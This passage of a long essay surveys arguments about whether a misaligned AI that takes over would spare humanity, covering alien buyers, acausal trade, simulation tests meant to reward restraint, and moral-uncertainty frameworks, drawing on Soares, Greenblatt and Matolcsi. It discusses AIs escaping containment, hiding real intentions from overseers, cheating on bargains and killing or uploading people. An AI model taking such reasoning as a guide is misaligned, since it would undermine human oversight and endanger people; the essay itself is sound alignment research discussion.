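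That motive is most likely to fall short when it comes to uploading. Greenblatt thinks it would be natural for an AI to follow a rule against uploading people who consider it death, unless there were no better option. The AI would gain little by breaking the rule, because moving people into shelters and scanning their brains would each delay it only briefly. But one of his critics thought an AI could reasonably decide that it knew better than we did what we would want after a month's thought. Another commenter bet that a significant portion of the population, including many religious people, would find uploading more frightening than death. An AI that asked them would learn this immediately, but one that relied on its own prediction of how they would feel in a month might scan them.

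## Payment by others

An AI that cared nothing for humans might still keep them alive if someone else paid it to. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt counts payment as one of two ways an AI could have a small motive to spare us; the other is that the AI itself cares about us. The payment could come from aliens the AI meets as it spreads through space, from distant civilisations it will never meet, or from whoever is running a simulation the AI may be in.

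### Selling humans to aliens

Aliens might want humans out of compassion or curiosity, and could give the AI galaxies in exchange or build whatever it likes. Soares accepts that an AI might sell them scans of our brains, and in 2022 he wrote that friendly buyers might then give us a small piece of their territory to live in. He did not regard this as humanity making a deal with the AI, because the AI would be selling us, and our future would depend on how kind and competent the aliens were.

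The AI would have to decide whether to keep any merchandise long before it met a customer. Expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, so even if both sides travelled at nearly the speed of light, they would not meet for at least 50 million years. Keeping humans pays if

chance of a sale × price > what the AI gives up

Suppose the AI sees a 1% chance of ever finding a buyer. If it delayed its expansion by a month so that people could live, it would lose about a quarter of a galaxy, so the delay would be worthwhile only if the buyer would pay more than 25 galaxies. For a buyer that owned 20 billion galaxies, this would be about one part in 800 million of its wealth. Keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth of the AI's resources, or a fiftieth of a galaxy, and then any price above two galaxies would be enough.

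Brain scans are therefore the safer investment, and they need no care during the 50 million years before payment. An impatient AI would not bother with scans either. If it valued things 0.001% less for each year it had to wait, a payment that far in the future would be worth practically nothing to it.

### Trading without contact

Acausal trade is an exchange between parties who cannot communicate. For example, two people might be in separate rooms, each with a button that takes a dollar from them and gives the other person ten. They can't talk, but each knows exactly how the other thinks. If each is willing to press only if the other would, both press, and each ends up nine dollars richer.

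An AI and a distant civilisation could trade in the same way if each could predict what the other would do. Many people who discuss this have in mind the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of an event happens, each in a separate branch that no longer affects the others. Humanity might build an aligned superintelligence in some branches, while an AI takes over in others. The successful humans could turn a few of their planets into paperclips if a paperclip-maximising AI in another branch spares the humans there. This would benefit the AI, as well as people who care much more about saving the Earth than about owning one more planet.

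Soares thinks people often mistake this kind of reasoning for good will. In his example, an AI plays a game against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The rock will do the same thing whatever the AI does, so the AI exploits it. Humans today are in much the same position, because we can't yet predict what a superintelligence would do and adjust our behaviour to match. One commenter pointed out that the party trading on our behalf would have to be the aligned AI we build in the branches where we succeed.

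In a 2024 exchange with Soares, Greenblatt described such a trade as insurance. Civilisations that do not yet know whether they will survive AI would all benefit from a policy under which the survivors pay the AIs that defeated the others. Soares worked through some illustrative numbers. If each survivor pays a millionth of its resources, one civilisation in a thousand survives, and the AIs want a thousand times what they give up because the deal is so remote and uncertain, each failed civilisation gets

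10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹²

of its universe. A trillionth might be enough to keep people as uploads, but would pay for only about two days' delay. To buy a month, the survivors would have to pay about seventeen times as much.

Soares's main worry was that civilisations' failures would be correlated. If alignment is too hard for nearly every civilisation like ours, the insurance pool will have many claims and few members able to pay them. He said people don't share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. Greenblatt replied that the smoker would have wanted to join at age ten, before starting to smoke, and that a civilisation that doesn't know its fate is still in that position. He also thought it very unlikely that more than 99.9% of the civilisations that now look about as competent as ours would fail. Greenblatt eventually agreed that outsiders were more likely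 to save humans out of kindness than under an insurance policy, though he still thought the insurance could matter.

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) relies on similarity between minds instead of prediction. If the universe is big enough, many distant minds reason much like the AI, so its choice is evidence about theirs. When it does a favour for strangers, it learns that others are probably doing favours too, some of which will benefit its goals. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips loses one planet by sparing the Earth, and deciding to spare it makes the AI one percentage point more confident that each of a thousand civilisations will give ten planets to paperclips. The AI then expects a hundred more planets to go to paperclips in return.

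But the AI's decision doesn't cause anyone to give it anything, so an AI that considers only the effects of its actions would not be interested. A paperclip maximiser may also think too differently from civilisations with planets to give away for its choice to be much evidence about theirs. One participant in the insurance debate was "pretty uncertain" about ECL and gave a 15% chance that something like it would save us.

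Any deal of this sort also has to be in place in time to influence the AI. Greenblatt noted in 2024 that the AI makes its largest sacrifices for humans during the takeover and just afterwards, when it may not yet be able to predict what a distant civilisation would do. If so, the civilisation will know that its offer couldn't have influenced the AI, and will have no reason to pay. In a later comment on his notes, he said it was quite plausible that an AI could manage acausal trade before its industry killed everyone, but he was less hopeful about cases where the best way to take over involves killing people.

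### Testing an AI in a simulation

An AI that can't predict distant civilisations may still wonder whether its world is real. In 2007, on the SL4 mailing list, Rolf Nelson suggested a way to use that doubt. He imagined a rogue AI that escapes in 2040 and is about to turn the whole Earth into a computer, because all it wants is to carry out some calculation to 400 decimal places. He proposed that people make a public promise in advance. If they built a friendly AI instead, they would ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI, with the same beliefs and observations, and watch what the copy did. They would switch the copy off if it tried to destroy humanity, and let it finish its calculation if it made itself friendly.

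A real rogue AI that had read this promise on the internet could not be sure it wasn't the copy. Nelson added that people didn't need to work out the details in advance. They could promise to ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best, and then act as if they had made that one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom briefly discussed the idea as "anthropic capture" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI that thinks it is probably in a simulation may start doing whatever it believes the simulators will reward. *Message to Any Future AI*, an essay written for an AI to find and read, argues that the AI is probably in a simulation that tests how benevolent it is towards humans. It adds that this simulation may be nested inside an unknown number of others, so an AI that seemed to have escaped into the real world might only have reached the next simulation.

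### Why Soares thinks we have nothing to sell

Soares wrote his 2022 argument for people who expected an AI to leave humanity a few stars because advanced decision theories favour cooperation. He accepted the theories but not the conclusion. A paperclip maximiser cooperates when it will get more paperclips that way. If humans build one by accident and it can take everything, it has no reason to leave them anything.

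Humans who have the AI locked in a computer might offer to let it out in return for half the universe. Soares thinks it would simply hack its way out, but even if it couldn't, the bargain would probably fail. If the humans would have let the AI out even if it had been planning to cheat them, it loses nothing by cheating once it has taken over.

So the humans would have to distinguish an AI that will keep its word from one that won't. A 50% chance that the AI is honest isn't enough. If they released it on those odds, because a quarter of the universe on average is better than nothing, they would release a dishonest AI on the same grounds. The AI would also try to look honest, and could hide its real intentions in parts of its mind that the humans didn't understand. Soares thinks that people who could read an AI's mind well enough to rule this out could probably build an aligned AI, and would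 have no need to bargain with a misaligned one.

Soares also considers humans asking for only one star, which would be 10⁻²⁴ of the AI's resources. If the chance that their decision to release the AI had depended on its honesty were even slightly above 10⁻²⁴, the AI would do better to give them the star. But he thinks a superintelligence could become confident to within 10⁻²⁴ that it hadn't. This would take about as much evidence as eighty coin tosses all coming up heads, which the AI could get by scanning people's brains and seeing that they had looked in the wrong place when checking its honesty.

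That is an extraordinary amount of confidence to have in anything, including one's own reasoning. But even with doubts, the AI would pay only if it thought its possible mistakes were more likely to make honesty profitable than wasteful. Soares thinks humans who can't read its mind give it no reason to believe that.

Soares also considers humans who promise to simulate the AI later and reward it for being generous. If the AI gives them half the universe and they return 1% of the universe to it, it ends up with 51%, whereas it would have 100% if it kept everything. Humans can't make the AI better off by returning part of what it gave them. Soares sees no particular reason why simulators from elsewhere would reward an AI for sparing humans rather than for pursuing its own goals well or filling the universe with corkscrews.

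### Ten planets for one

David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) accepts much of this, but the resources come from a civilisation that solved alignment without any help from the AI and went on to own a large part of its universe. Despite the title, Matolcsi says his plan involves no clever trick. Humans in lucky worlds rescue humans in unlucky ones by giving up planets they could have used themselves.

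The successful civilisation first simulates many societies that are about to build a superintelligence. The simulations only have to fool a young AI that is just capable enough to take over its world. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, the civilisation could use real planets, let life evolve on them under a sky of fake stars, and watch with tiny robots. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these societies, the civilisation observes what it does.

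To pass the test, the AI must secure its position and prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, but otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then change its own code so that it will never harm humans and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, stepping in only when they are about to wipe themselves out. It must make this change before it is intelligent enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, to use as it likes so long as it doesn't torture anyone. An AI that attacks the humans, or starts testing whether its world is real, can expect at best a computer to keep running on.

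It matters that the AI makes its promise to humans early. A real AI that passes the test will go on to settle other galaxies, and as its world gets bigger it will become surer that nobody is simulating it. By then, the promise will already be part of its code.

Consider how this looks to a paperclip maximiser. Let s be the chance it gives to being in one of these simulations. If it spares the Earth, it gains ten planets if it is in a simulation and loses one if it isn't:

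expected gain = 10 × s − 1 × (1 − s) = 11s − 1

This is positive whenever s is greater than one in eleven, or about 9%. Matolcsi gives an example in which half of civilisations solve alignment, and each of those runs two simulations of an AI takeover. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so s is two thirds and the AI expects to gain about 6.3 planets by sparing the Earth.

| Chance of being in a simulation (s) | Expected gain from sparing the Earth |
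|---|---|
| 1% | loses 0.89 of a planet |
| 9% | about zero |
| 50% | gains 4.5 planets |
| 67% | gains 6.3 planets |

Soares objected, correctly, that the number of simulations makes no difference to an AI that cares about paperclips everywhere. Such an AI would be equally happy with one simulation that gave it twenty planets. But the deal is still good for it because, across all the branches, AIs that spare their humans give up one planet for every twenty that the successful humans give out. Matolcsi agreed that an ideal reasoner would see it this way, but kept the many simulations for AIs that aren't ideal reasoners and might be more swayed by the thought that they are probably in a simulation.

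An AI could also ignore the whole argument. Matolcsi notes that some very politically shrewd people would never let a claim about simulations affect their actions, and an AI might have a similar temperament.

### What a delay does to the price

The AI would lose much more than a planet if keeping humans alive slowed its expansion. Matolcsi argues from Ord's estimates that humans could still make up the loss. He suggests asking each simulated AI how much it expects to lose and giving it significantly more than that. If the AI was going to pause anyway to check its probes, it could build its first factories on Mars in the meantime.

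How much would the successful humans have to pay? Let q be the share of branches in which they succeed, c the share of its resources that the AI gives up by waiting, and h the share of theirs that the humans pay. An AI that wants as much as possible across all the branches will accept if

h > c × (1 − q) ÷ q

| Branches in which humanity succeeds | Payment for a month's delay, no rivals | Payment for a year's delay, rivals 100 million light years away |
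|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 in 60 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 7 billion | 1 in 11 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 600 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 100 |

The first few rows would be easy to cover. If the universe were divided equally among the eight billion people now living, eighty of them could cover the year's delay in the top row by giving up their whole shares, or 8,000 could by giving up 1% each. People uninterested in the scheme wouldn't have to contribute. The bottom row is harder, but humanity could still cover it if it badly wanted to save its counterparts.

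### How many branches succeed?

Soares thinks that the fraction of branches in which humanity succeeds may be far below one in a million. Someone's 20% estimate of humanity's chances reflects their own uncertainty, and doesn't imply that humanity succeeds in 20% of the branches that start from today. Our situation may already be hopeless in nearly all of them, or fine in nearly all of them, and we can't tell which. If success requires 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, humanity succeeds in only 2⁻⁷⁵ of the branches. That is one in 38 sextillion, which is about the number of stars in the reachable universe, so even if the survivors gave away everything they had, they could barely buy a single star for the other branches.

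Matolcsi answered that the payment could come from any civilisation similar enough to ours that his writing down the plan here is evidence that someone there would carry it out. That could include worlds that separated from ours 200 years ago, not just those that branch off from today. Greenblatt added that Soares's own birth depended on tiny random events a few decades ago. If the risk of a takeover would be just one in ten billion higher had Soares never been born, then a little randomness at that time could change the risk by at least that much, which is trillions of times more than 2⁻⁷⁵.

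Soares agreed that 75 lucky events would very likely be enough if they began fifty years ago, since they could change who was born. He had been thinking of branches that separate near the end and contain the same people. Survivors in those branches would care most about us in particular, but there may be almost none of them. Survivors in branches that separated long ago are more plentiful but have many more doomed worlds to consider. That is less of a problem than it sounds, because there are also more survivors to contribute, and what each has to give up depends on the ratio of doomed worlds to survivors.

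The survivors would also have to know what to pay. Soares pointed out that AIs will want different things, and that the survivors couldn't easily work out whether the one that killed their counterparts wanted paperclips or gold obelisks. If it takes a hundred yes-or-no questions to describe an AI's values, there are about 10³⁰ possible AIs, far too many for one civilisation to pay. But each civilisation could choose at random which AIs to pay, by simulating how AIs come about. Each kind of AI would then be as common among those that get paid as among those that take over, and on average would receive more than it gave up.

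Soares at first rejected this reply because he thought simulators would guess too poorly which AIs really arise. Matolcsi offered him a bet, and Soares changed his mind while they were settling the terms. He was persuaded partly because a civilisation could wait until real aliens nearby were about to launch a misaligned AI, and simulate that one. But he thought this made the simulation unnecessary. The civilisation could introduce itself, buy the makers from the AI for one star and give them another to live on, instead of hiding and then giving the AI two stars for having given its makers one. That would be another sale to aliens, which Soares thinks we should expect to turn out weird rather than nice. He conceded that the share of aliens who would buy us to honour a bargain, and not on a whim, isn't vanishingly small.

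### Would anyone keep the promise?

In a comment on Matolcsi's post, Wei Dai, who has long written about decision theory, doubted that people today can commit their descendants to anything. A child who promises to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures will ignore the promise as an adult. Similarly, people who have survived the arrival of superintelligence may no longer feel the fear that made the plan attractive. Matolcsi already had this worry, and had wanted to make a commitment because he expected his future self to find ten planets too much to give up.

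He replied that an adult might well keep a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of a fortune on action figures. Wei Dai thought the comparison understated what his descendants would be giving up. An extra dollar means little to rich people now because they have little left to buy. But a future utilitarian can always use another planet to create more happy lives, so they may mind losing each planet as much as the last.

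However, the AI doesn't need to be certain of the reward. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the simulators will reward it, the ten planets are worth five to it, and it should spare the Earth whenever s is above one in six. If it thinks the chance is 10%, they are worth one planet, and s has to be above a half. The simulators could make up for the AI's doubts by offering more, unless it was sure that nobody would reward it.

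Soares expected the survivors to have better uses for their planets than saving the Earth in other worlds, and suggested that one big universe may be more than twice as much fun as two small ones. Matolcsi found this baffling, since many people plainly want to save the Earth in other worlds. He thought the future wouldn't be much of a success unless at least a small minority still wanted to and was free to. He also thought that anyone who holds Soares's position should stop telling parents that AI will kill their children unless they also say that a billionth of humanity's future wealth might prevent it.

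After the discussion, he no longer favoured a firm promise. A civilisation known to always keep its acausal commitments might be easy to blackmail, so he agreed with a commenter that nobody should commit to a specific plan before working out how to deal with this risk.

### Competing simulations

Another commenter objected that the AI could run simulations too. After taking over, it could simulate its own early life, with young AIs killing their humans and carrying on with their plans undisturbed. If it ran far more of these simulations than the humans ran of theirs, a young AI would conclude that it was probably in a simulation where killing its humans would not disrupt its plans. The commenter thought the AI would easily run more simulations than the humans, because it expects to own most of the universes.

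An AI that simulates itself can counter a plan that relies on the number of simulations, but not one that relies on payment. A paperclip maximiser gains no planets by simulating itself, and the humans' offer of ten planets for one still stands. To offset that offer, the AI would have to use its own planets to pay its simulated copies more for killing humans than the humans pay for sparing them. Matolcsi doubts that an AI with no special interest in the Earth would do this.

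Matolcsi first hoped that an AI which did go by the number of simulations, and cared mainly about its own survival, might hand the whole world back to humans, since that would give it the best chance of surviving if it was being tested. Greenblatt pointed out that everyone else could make demands of such an AI in the same way. If many civilisations compete to influence it with simulations, none can expect to gain much by using few resources. Matolcsi agreed that this part of his plan was likely to fail, but the offer of ten planets to a paperclip maximiser doesn't depend on it.

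The young AI may also suspect that its simulators aren't friendly to humanity. One commenter suggested that they might be descendants of crows, in which case the AI might do better to look after crows. Matolcsi thinks the AI would find humanity's descendants a much more natural guess, because they would have good reason to study the moment when their ancestors nearly lost everything. Those who were friendly to humans would have at least as much reason to study it as a misaligned AI would.

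Other simulators would matter only if they wanted something that conflicted with sparing humans. If someone offers the AI a reward for making corkscrews, it can make them in another galaxy, or make objects that serve as both paperclips and corkscrews, and still receive ten planets for leaving Earth alone. Most of what other simulators might want is similarly compatible with sparing humans, since very few of them share humans' special reason to care what happens on Earth.

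*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* proposes simulations that test strong agents and reward them for protecting weak ones, whoever the weak ones are. Such tests might protect humans even if the simulators had never heard of us, because an AI that expected to be tested would have reason to spare us. The essay argues that the tests would influence many sophisticated AIs, such as one that wants the highest average density of paperclips across all worlds. But some versions of the rule would let an AI protect us by stopping us from doing things we wanted to do.

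### Offers and threats

A superintelligence might refuse to give in to threats, because an agent that gives in will attract more of them. Soares thinks a well-designed one would refuse even if the people making the threat were certain to carry it out. Nelson's original idea is open to this objection, since it relied on switching the AI off if it misbehaved. Someone objected that a rogue AI could, before looking at the outside world, alter itself so that it couldn't understand such threats.

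One way to tell an offer from a threat is to ask whether the AI would have been better off if the other party had never thought of dealing with it. A paperclip maximiser that turns down ten planets has as many paperclips as it would have had without the offer. Matolcsi agreed with Soares, partly for moral reasons, that nobody should punish an AI for refusing. He also wanted even an AI that failed the test to be glad that someone had created it, so it would get a computer to run on.

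But some AIs could still be worse off, such as one that cares only about how well its copies do on average. If nobody simulates it, its single real copy takes over the universe and gets a perfect score of 1. If someone creates 99 simulated copies and gives each a modest retirement worth 0.1 for failing the test, the average falls to about 0.11. This AI would prefer not to be simulated, and Soares would expect it to treat the simulators' offer as a threat and ignore it. Whether the plan is an offer or a threat therefore depends partly on what the AI wants.

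### What the buyer wants

Even if the AI accepts payment, it will deliver only what the buyer asked for. In his published terms, Matolcsi would pay ten planets for leaving people alone, with a deduction for each person killed during the takeover, and up to ten more for improvements to the Earth that its inhabitants didn't object to. He would pay two planets if the AI preserved only some free human population, or if it killed everyone and ran their uploads. The deductions for killings would hardly deter an AI that could win the whole universe by using nuclear weapons, and Matolcsi accepted that his plan wouldn't prevent such deaths.

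Soares argued that humans couldn't describe what they wanted precisely enough for an AI to deliver it, because describing this is a large part of the alignment problem. Matolcsi thought this mattered less when the AI was trying to please a judge. It learned in training to predict which answers people would reward, and it could predict in the same way what their descendants would reward. He also asked only that the AI leave people alive on Earth to have children, not that it create an ideal future.

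Other buyers could want something quite different. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes pointed out that some aliens might care about humanity but prefer a perfect stored copy of it to a civilisation that had spent millions of years developing in poor conditions. Others might see us only as a curiosity, and many might want to put us in a pleasant zoo designed partly for their own purposes. The commenter compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists, which is weaker if there are many possible gods who want different things.

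The commenter also thought that an AI that didn't yet know its customers would prefer to scan everyone. It could sell the scans to almost any of these buyers, or use the scans to rebuild the solar system for a customer who wanted living people. It would lose only the few buyers who insisted that the original people live on without interruption. If it instead kept everyone alive and free, it would appeal mainly to those few, and no curious zookeepers would bid up the price.

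Greenblatt thinks it about 75% likely that trade would give an AI enough reason to keep humans alive, if the AI cares about such trades and nobody pays more for another outcome. He asked whether it wouldn't be surprising if the highest bidder wanted to do something to humans nearly as bad as killing them. He expects much of the effort to save humans to come from people or aliens who want to satisfy our preferences, and they would have little reason to pay for something we would consider as bad as death. The commenter replied that aliens could care about so many different things that it would be strange if their wishes matched ours exactly.

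Buyers who want different things don't always have to outbid one another. If the AI can scan a brain without destroying it, it can sell copies to the collectors and still leave living people free, as other buyers want. The two groups would conflict only if the collectors insisted on having the only humans in existence. But if scanning kills, the AI has to choose between scanning people and sparing them before it receives any bids, and the commenter's argument suggests that it would scan them.

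## Moral uncertainty as a reason to spare humans

An AI that expects nothing in return might still spare humans because it isn't sure that killing them would be acceptable. Similarly, someone who thinks eating meat is probably fine may give it up because vegetarian food is nearly as good and they could be wrong about the ethics. Moral uncertainty like this means having some credence in several moral views instead of certainty in one. A morally uncertain AI wouldn't need to be kind to spare us. It could believe that human lives are almost certainly worthless and still leave us alone in case it was wrong.

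Few people have applied this idea to a misaligned AI. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* includes caring and payment among the reasons for sparing humans, but not moral doubt. The most direct application is *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström and colleagues, 2023), an open letter that asks a future superintelligence to consider that exterminating humanity might violate a universal morality it may have yet to discover. This argument gets one paragraph alongside some fifteen others, most of which appeal to the AI's self-interest. *Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025) updated the letter and tried to make its arguments less centred on humans. James Miller, the letter's first author, estimates our chance of survival at 10–40% in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, but he relies mainly on the possibility that an AI would find humans useful. The detailed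 theory of moral uncertainty comes from philosophers writing about human decisions.

### Averaging over moral views

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe Susan, who can give a drug to Anne, a human, or to Charlotte, a chimpanzee, or split it between them. The whole drug would give Anne 50 units of welfare or Charlotte 100, while splitting it would give each of them 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, because on each another option is a little better. But giving it all to either patient risks a serious wrong, so splitting seems the sensible choice.

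MacAskill and his co-authors explain this with a rule called maximising expected choiceworthiness. The choiceworthiness of an option is the strength of the moral reasons for choosing it. Susan should work this out on each view, weight it by her credence in that view, and add up the results:

expected choiceworthiness = sum over all views of (credence in the view × choiceworthiness on that view)

Giving the whole drug to either patient scores 50. Splitting it scores 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 98 = 73.5.

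Here is how the rule could protect humans, using invented numbers. An AI is almost sure that humans don't matter, but it has a credence of 1 in 10,000 that killing humanity is as bad as losing a thousandth of everything it values. Its expected loss from killing us is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

of everything it values. If sparing us costs 10⁻⁹, it should spare us, and it could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without changing its decision. The table shows the smallest credence that would be enough.

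| How bad killing humanity might be, as a share of everything the AI values | Credence needed if sparing humans costs a billionth | Credence needed for a month's delay, no rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 6 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 60 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 60,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | certainty | 1 in 60 |

A credence of one in a million is very low for a moral view that many thoughtful people have held. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be overconfident to give almost no credence to the view that some acts are absolutely wrong, since Kant seems to have held it. Nearly every moral tradition condemns killing everyone, and an AI that had learned from human writing would know this. But how serious the AI thinks the wrong would be matters just as much as its credence. It could think that killing humans is probably wrong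 and still consider it a tiny wrong compared with losing a galaxy, as in the bottom row.

### Wanting to do what is right

The rule is meant for people who are "morally conscientious", meaning that they try to find out what is right and care about doing it. An AI that does not care about doing what is right could be 99% sure that killing people is wrong and do it anyway, much as a burglar may break into a house knowing that burglary is wrong.

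Some philosophers think that caring about rightness as such is a kind of fetishism, and that a good person instead cares about things like other people's welfare and keeping promises. MacAskill and his co-authors reply that a good person cares about both, because otherwise discovering that an action was wrong wouldn't move them to change. An AI might care about honesty and avoiding pain but not about doing right in general. It would then have no reason to act on a moral view that it thought was probably false.

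Philosophers disagree about whether intelligence alone would make an AI care about morality. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that if there are objective moral truths, a vastly intelligent mind would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its goals. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) accepts that this could happen, but only if the right versions of three disputed theories are all true: that there are moral facts (realism), that moral judgements are beliefs about them (cognitivism), and that judging an act right gives you a motive to do it (internalism). Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that a superintelligence could have bad goals even if realism and internalism are true.

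But an AI could spare us without becoming good. If moral beliefs always bring some motive with them, as internalists hold, that motive might be enough to make the AI give up a billionth of its resources, even if other motives easily outweigh it and most of the AI's behaviour stays the same. An internalist could also say that a mind without any such motive is only reporting what humans would call wrong, and isn't really making moral judgements, in which case internalism wouldn't help us.

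Even an AI that cared about morality might reach what we would consider the wrong conclusion. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) considers AIs that reason their way to utilitarianism and try to maximise the total pleasure of all sentient beings. Carlsmith pointed out that human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. We would be much safer if the AIs adopted Kant's view that one must never treat a being capable of reason merely as a means.

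Developers could also try to build moral uncertainty into AI systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends that AI systems respect a plurality of human values, perhaps by using theories of moral uncertainty. This might only partly work. For example, training could produce an AI that wants to do right but has terrible ideas about what is right, and takes over the world to put them into practice. The precautionary argument applies best to a misaligned AI like this, and does nothing to restrain one that only wants paperclips.

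### What a galaxy is worth on another view

The sum also requires the AI to compare how much is at stake on different moral views, and there may be no correct way to do so. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who thinks that human welfare matters 10,000 times as much as animal welfare, but suspects that they matter equally. If they do matter equally, that could mean either that animals matter far more than the person thought, so eating chicken risks a grave wrong, or that humans matter far less, so eating chicken is no worse than it seemed.

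An AI would face the same ambiguity. Suppose sparing humanity means a month's delay, which loses the AI about 25 billion stars. Its main view is that humanity is worth one star, but it has a credence of 1 in 10,000 in a rival view on which humanity is worth a thousandth of the reachable universe, or 20 million galaxies. If galaxies are worth the same on both views, killing humanity has an expected loss of about 2,000 galaxies, so the AI would accept the delay. If humanity is worth the same on both views instead, the expected loss is only one star, so the AI would kill humanity.

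MacAskill and his co-authors would treat these as two rival views and have the AI divide its credence between them. This helps humans because the view with more at stake has more influence on the total. Even if the AI gave the higher-stakes view only a hundredth of that credence, the expected loss from killing us would still be 20 galaxies.

For moral views that can't be compared, one proposal is to rescale each view's scores so that they vary by the same amount across the available options. The result depends on which options the AI includes. Suppose its main view favors killing humans because sparing them would cause a month's delay, while a view it finds less likely gives most weight to whether humans live. If the only options are to kill humans or spare them, the choice matters equally on both views after rescaling, so the AI follows the likelier view and kills them. If the options include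 everything it could do with the universe, a month's delay hardly affects the score on its main view, but killing humans still makes a huge difference on the other, so the AI would spare them.

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, proposes that AI systems should sometimes have no exchange rate between competing goods, so that they can regard two outcomes as incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. His argument starts from proofs that no consistent ranking of populations can satisfy all of several principles that most people find compelling. He also conjectures that agents who are unsure what is right are more likely to tolerate the agency of others. But he admits that it is hard to say what an AI should do when its options are incomparable. It could do nothing or ask people to decide, either of which would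 spare us, or it could choose at random, which would give us even odds of survival.

### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

If the stakes are high enough, even a tiny credence can decide what an AI does. Suppose an AI has a credence of one in a billion that killing humanity is a trillion times worse than losing everything it values. Killing us would then have an expected loss a thousand times greater than losing everything it values, so it would spare us even if that meant losing everything. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, calls a decision theory fanatical if it lets unlikely but enormous payoffs dominate decisions. But an AI with a 1 in 10,000 credence that it is about to lose a thousandth of what it values isn't being fanatical when it takes precautions. People guard against much smaller risks when they wear seat belts on short trips.

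However, an AI that gives weight to unlikely moral views that favor sparing us must give weight to every other view too. Suppose it also sees a 1 in 10,000 chance that it ought to fill the universe with as many happy minds as possible. On this view, waiting a month to save humans loses one part in 60 billion of all possible value. That is normally far too little to outweigh the case for sparing us. But if the happy minds would make the universe more than about 60 million times as valuable as the AI had thought, the delay becomes the greater moral risk. *Moral extension risk* describes how a morally motivated superintelligence could come to see any delay as a serious moral loss for this reason, because the beings that might replace us could matter many orders of magnitude more than we do. The essay adds, however, that actively harming people may be harder to justify than failing to create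 better successors.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. This theory could dominate all of someone's moral decisions even if they had very little credence in it. An AI in that position might carefully preserve the biosphere but remove humans because they kill insects.

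Infinite stakes are a worse problem. Any option might be infinitely right on one view and infinitely wrong on another, and then the rule can't recommend anything. MacAskill and colleagues reply that decisions under ordinary factual uncertainty have the same problem, so a solution there should work here too. Baker doubts this, and also argues that rescaling the views so that they vary equally doesn't solve the problem. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that a tiny chance of something vastly better can be worth more than a certain, moderate good.

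An AI could avoid most of the trouble by ignoring very unlikely moral views. But if it ignored every view with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, it would also ignore the view with a 1 in 10,000 chance that gave it a reason to spare us.

### One delegate in ten thousand

In 2009, Nick Bostrom suggested a different approach, which he was developing with Toby Ord. You imagine that each moral view sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to your credence in it, and you do what the parliament decides. Bostrom (2009) called this "a kind of metaphor" and didn't think it was exactly correct.

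In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates bargain before they vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, but since the delegates don't know this, even a large majority has a reason to make deals with small minorities.

Suppose an AI decides what to do with the reachable universe through a moral parliament of 10,000 delegates, one of whom speaks for humans. Without a deal, this delegate can vote to give everything to humans. That vote has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, so the other delegates expect to lose a ten-thousandth of everything. They could instead offer to delay expansion for a month, which would lose them one part in 60 billion, about six million times less. The delegate should accept if it values keeping existing humans alive more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting everything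 it wants. Humans would then survive, much as they would if the AI cared about them in proportion to the delegate's share of the parliament.

This doesn't require a common scale, and a delegate can't gain votes by claiming that the stakes are enormous. But the parliament has to consider many decisions together. If it votes only on whether to kill or spare humans, our delegate has nothing to trade and loses by 9,999 votes to one. Newberry and Ord say that bundling more decisions leaves more room for compromise, but that considering all of one's future decisions at once would be impossibly complicated for a person. A superintelligence might be able to consider them all.

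Separate votes can also produce cyclic preferences. With three views of equal weight, the parliament might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and so make a series of choices that every delegate would regret. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that problems like this lead people back to maximising expected choiceworthiness. An AI trying to be consistent might do the same, and fanaticism would again be a danger.

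### Waiting before doing something irreversible

Even an AI with no interest in morality might be unsure about its own values. Miller and colleagues suggest that training could give an AI goals it doesn't fully understand, or that it might have hidden its real goals from itself so that nobody could exploit them. If it killed everyone and then found that it wanted people around, it might be unable to undo the mistake. Waiting has what economists call option value, because the AI could still kill people later.

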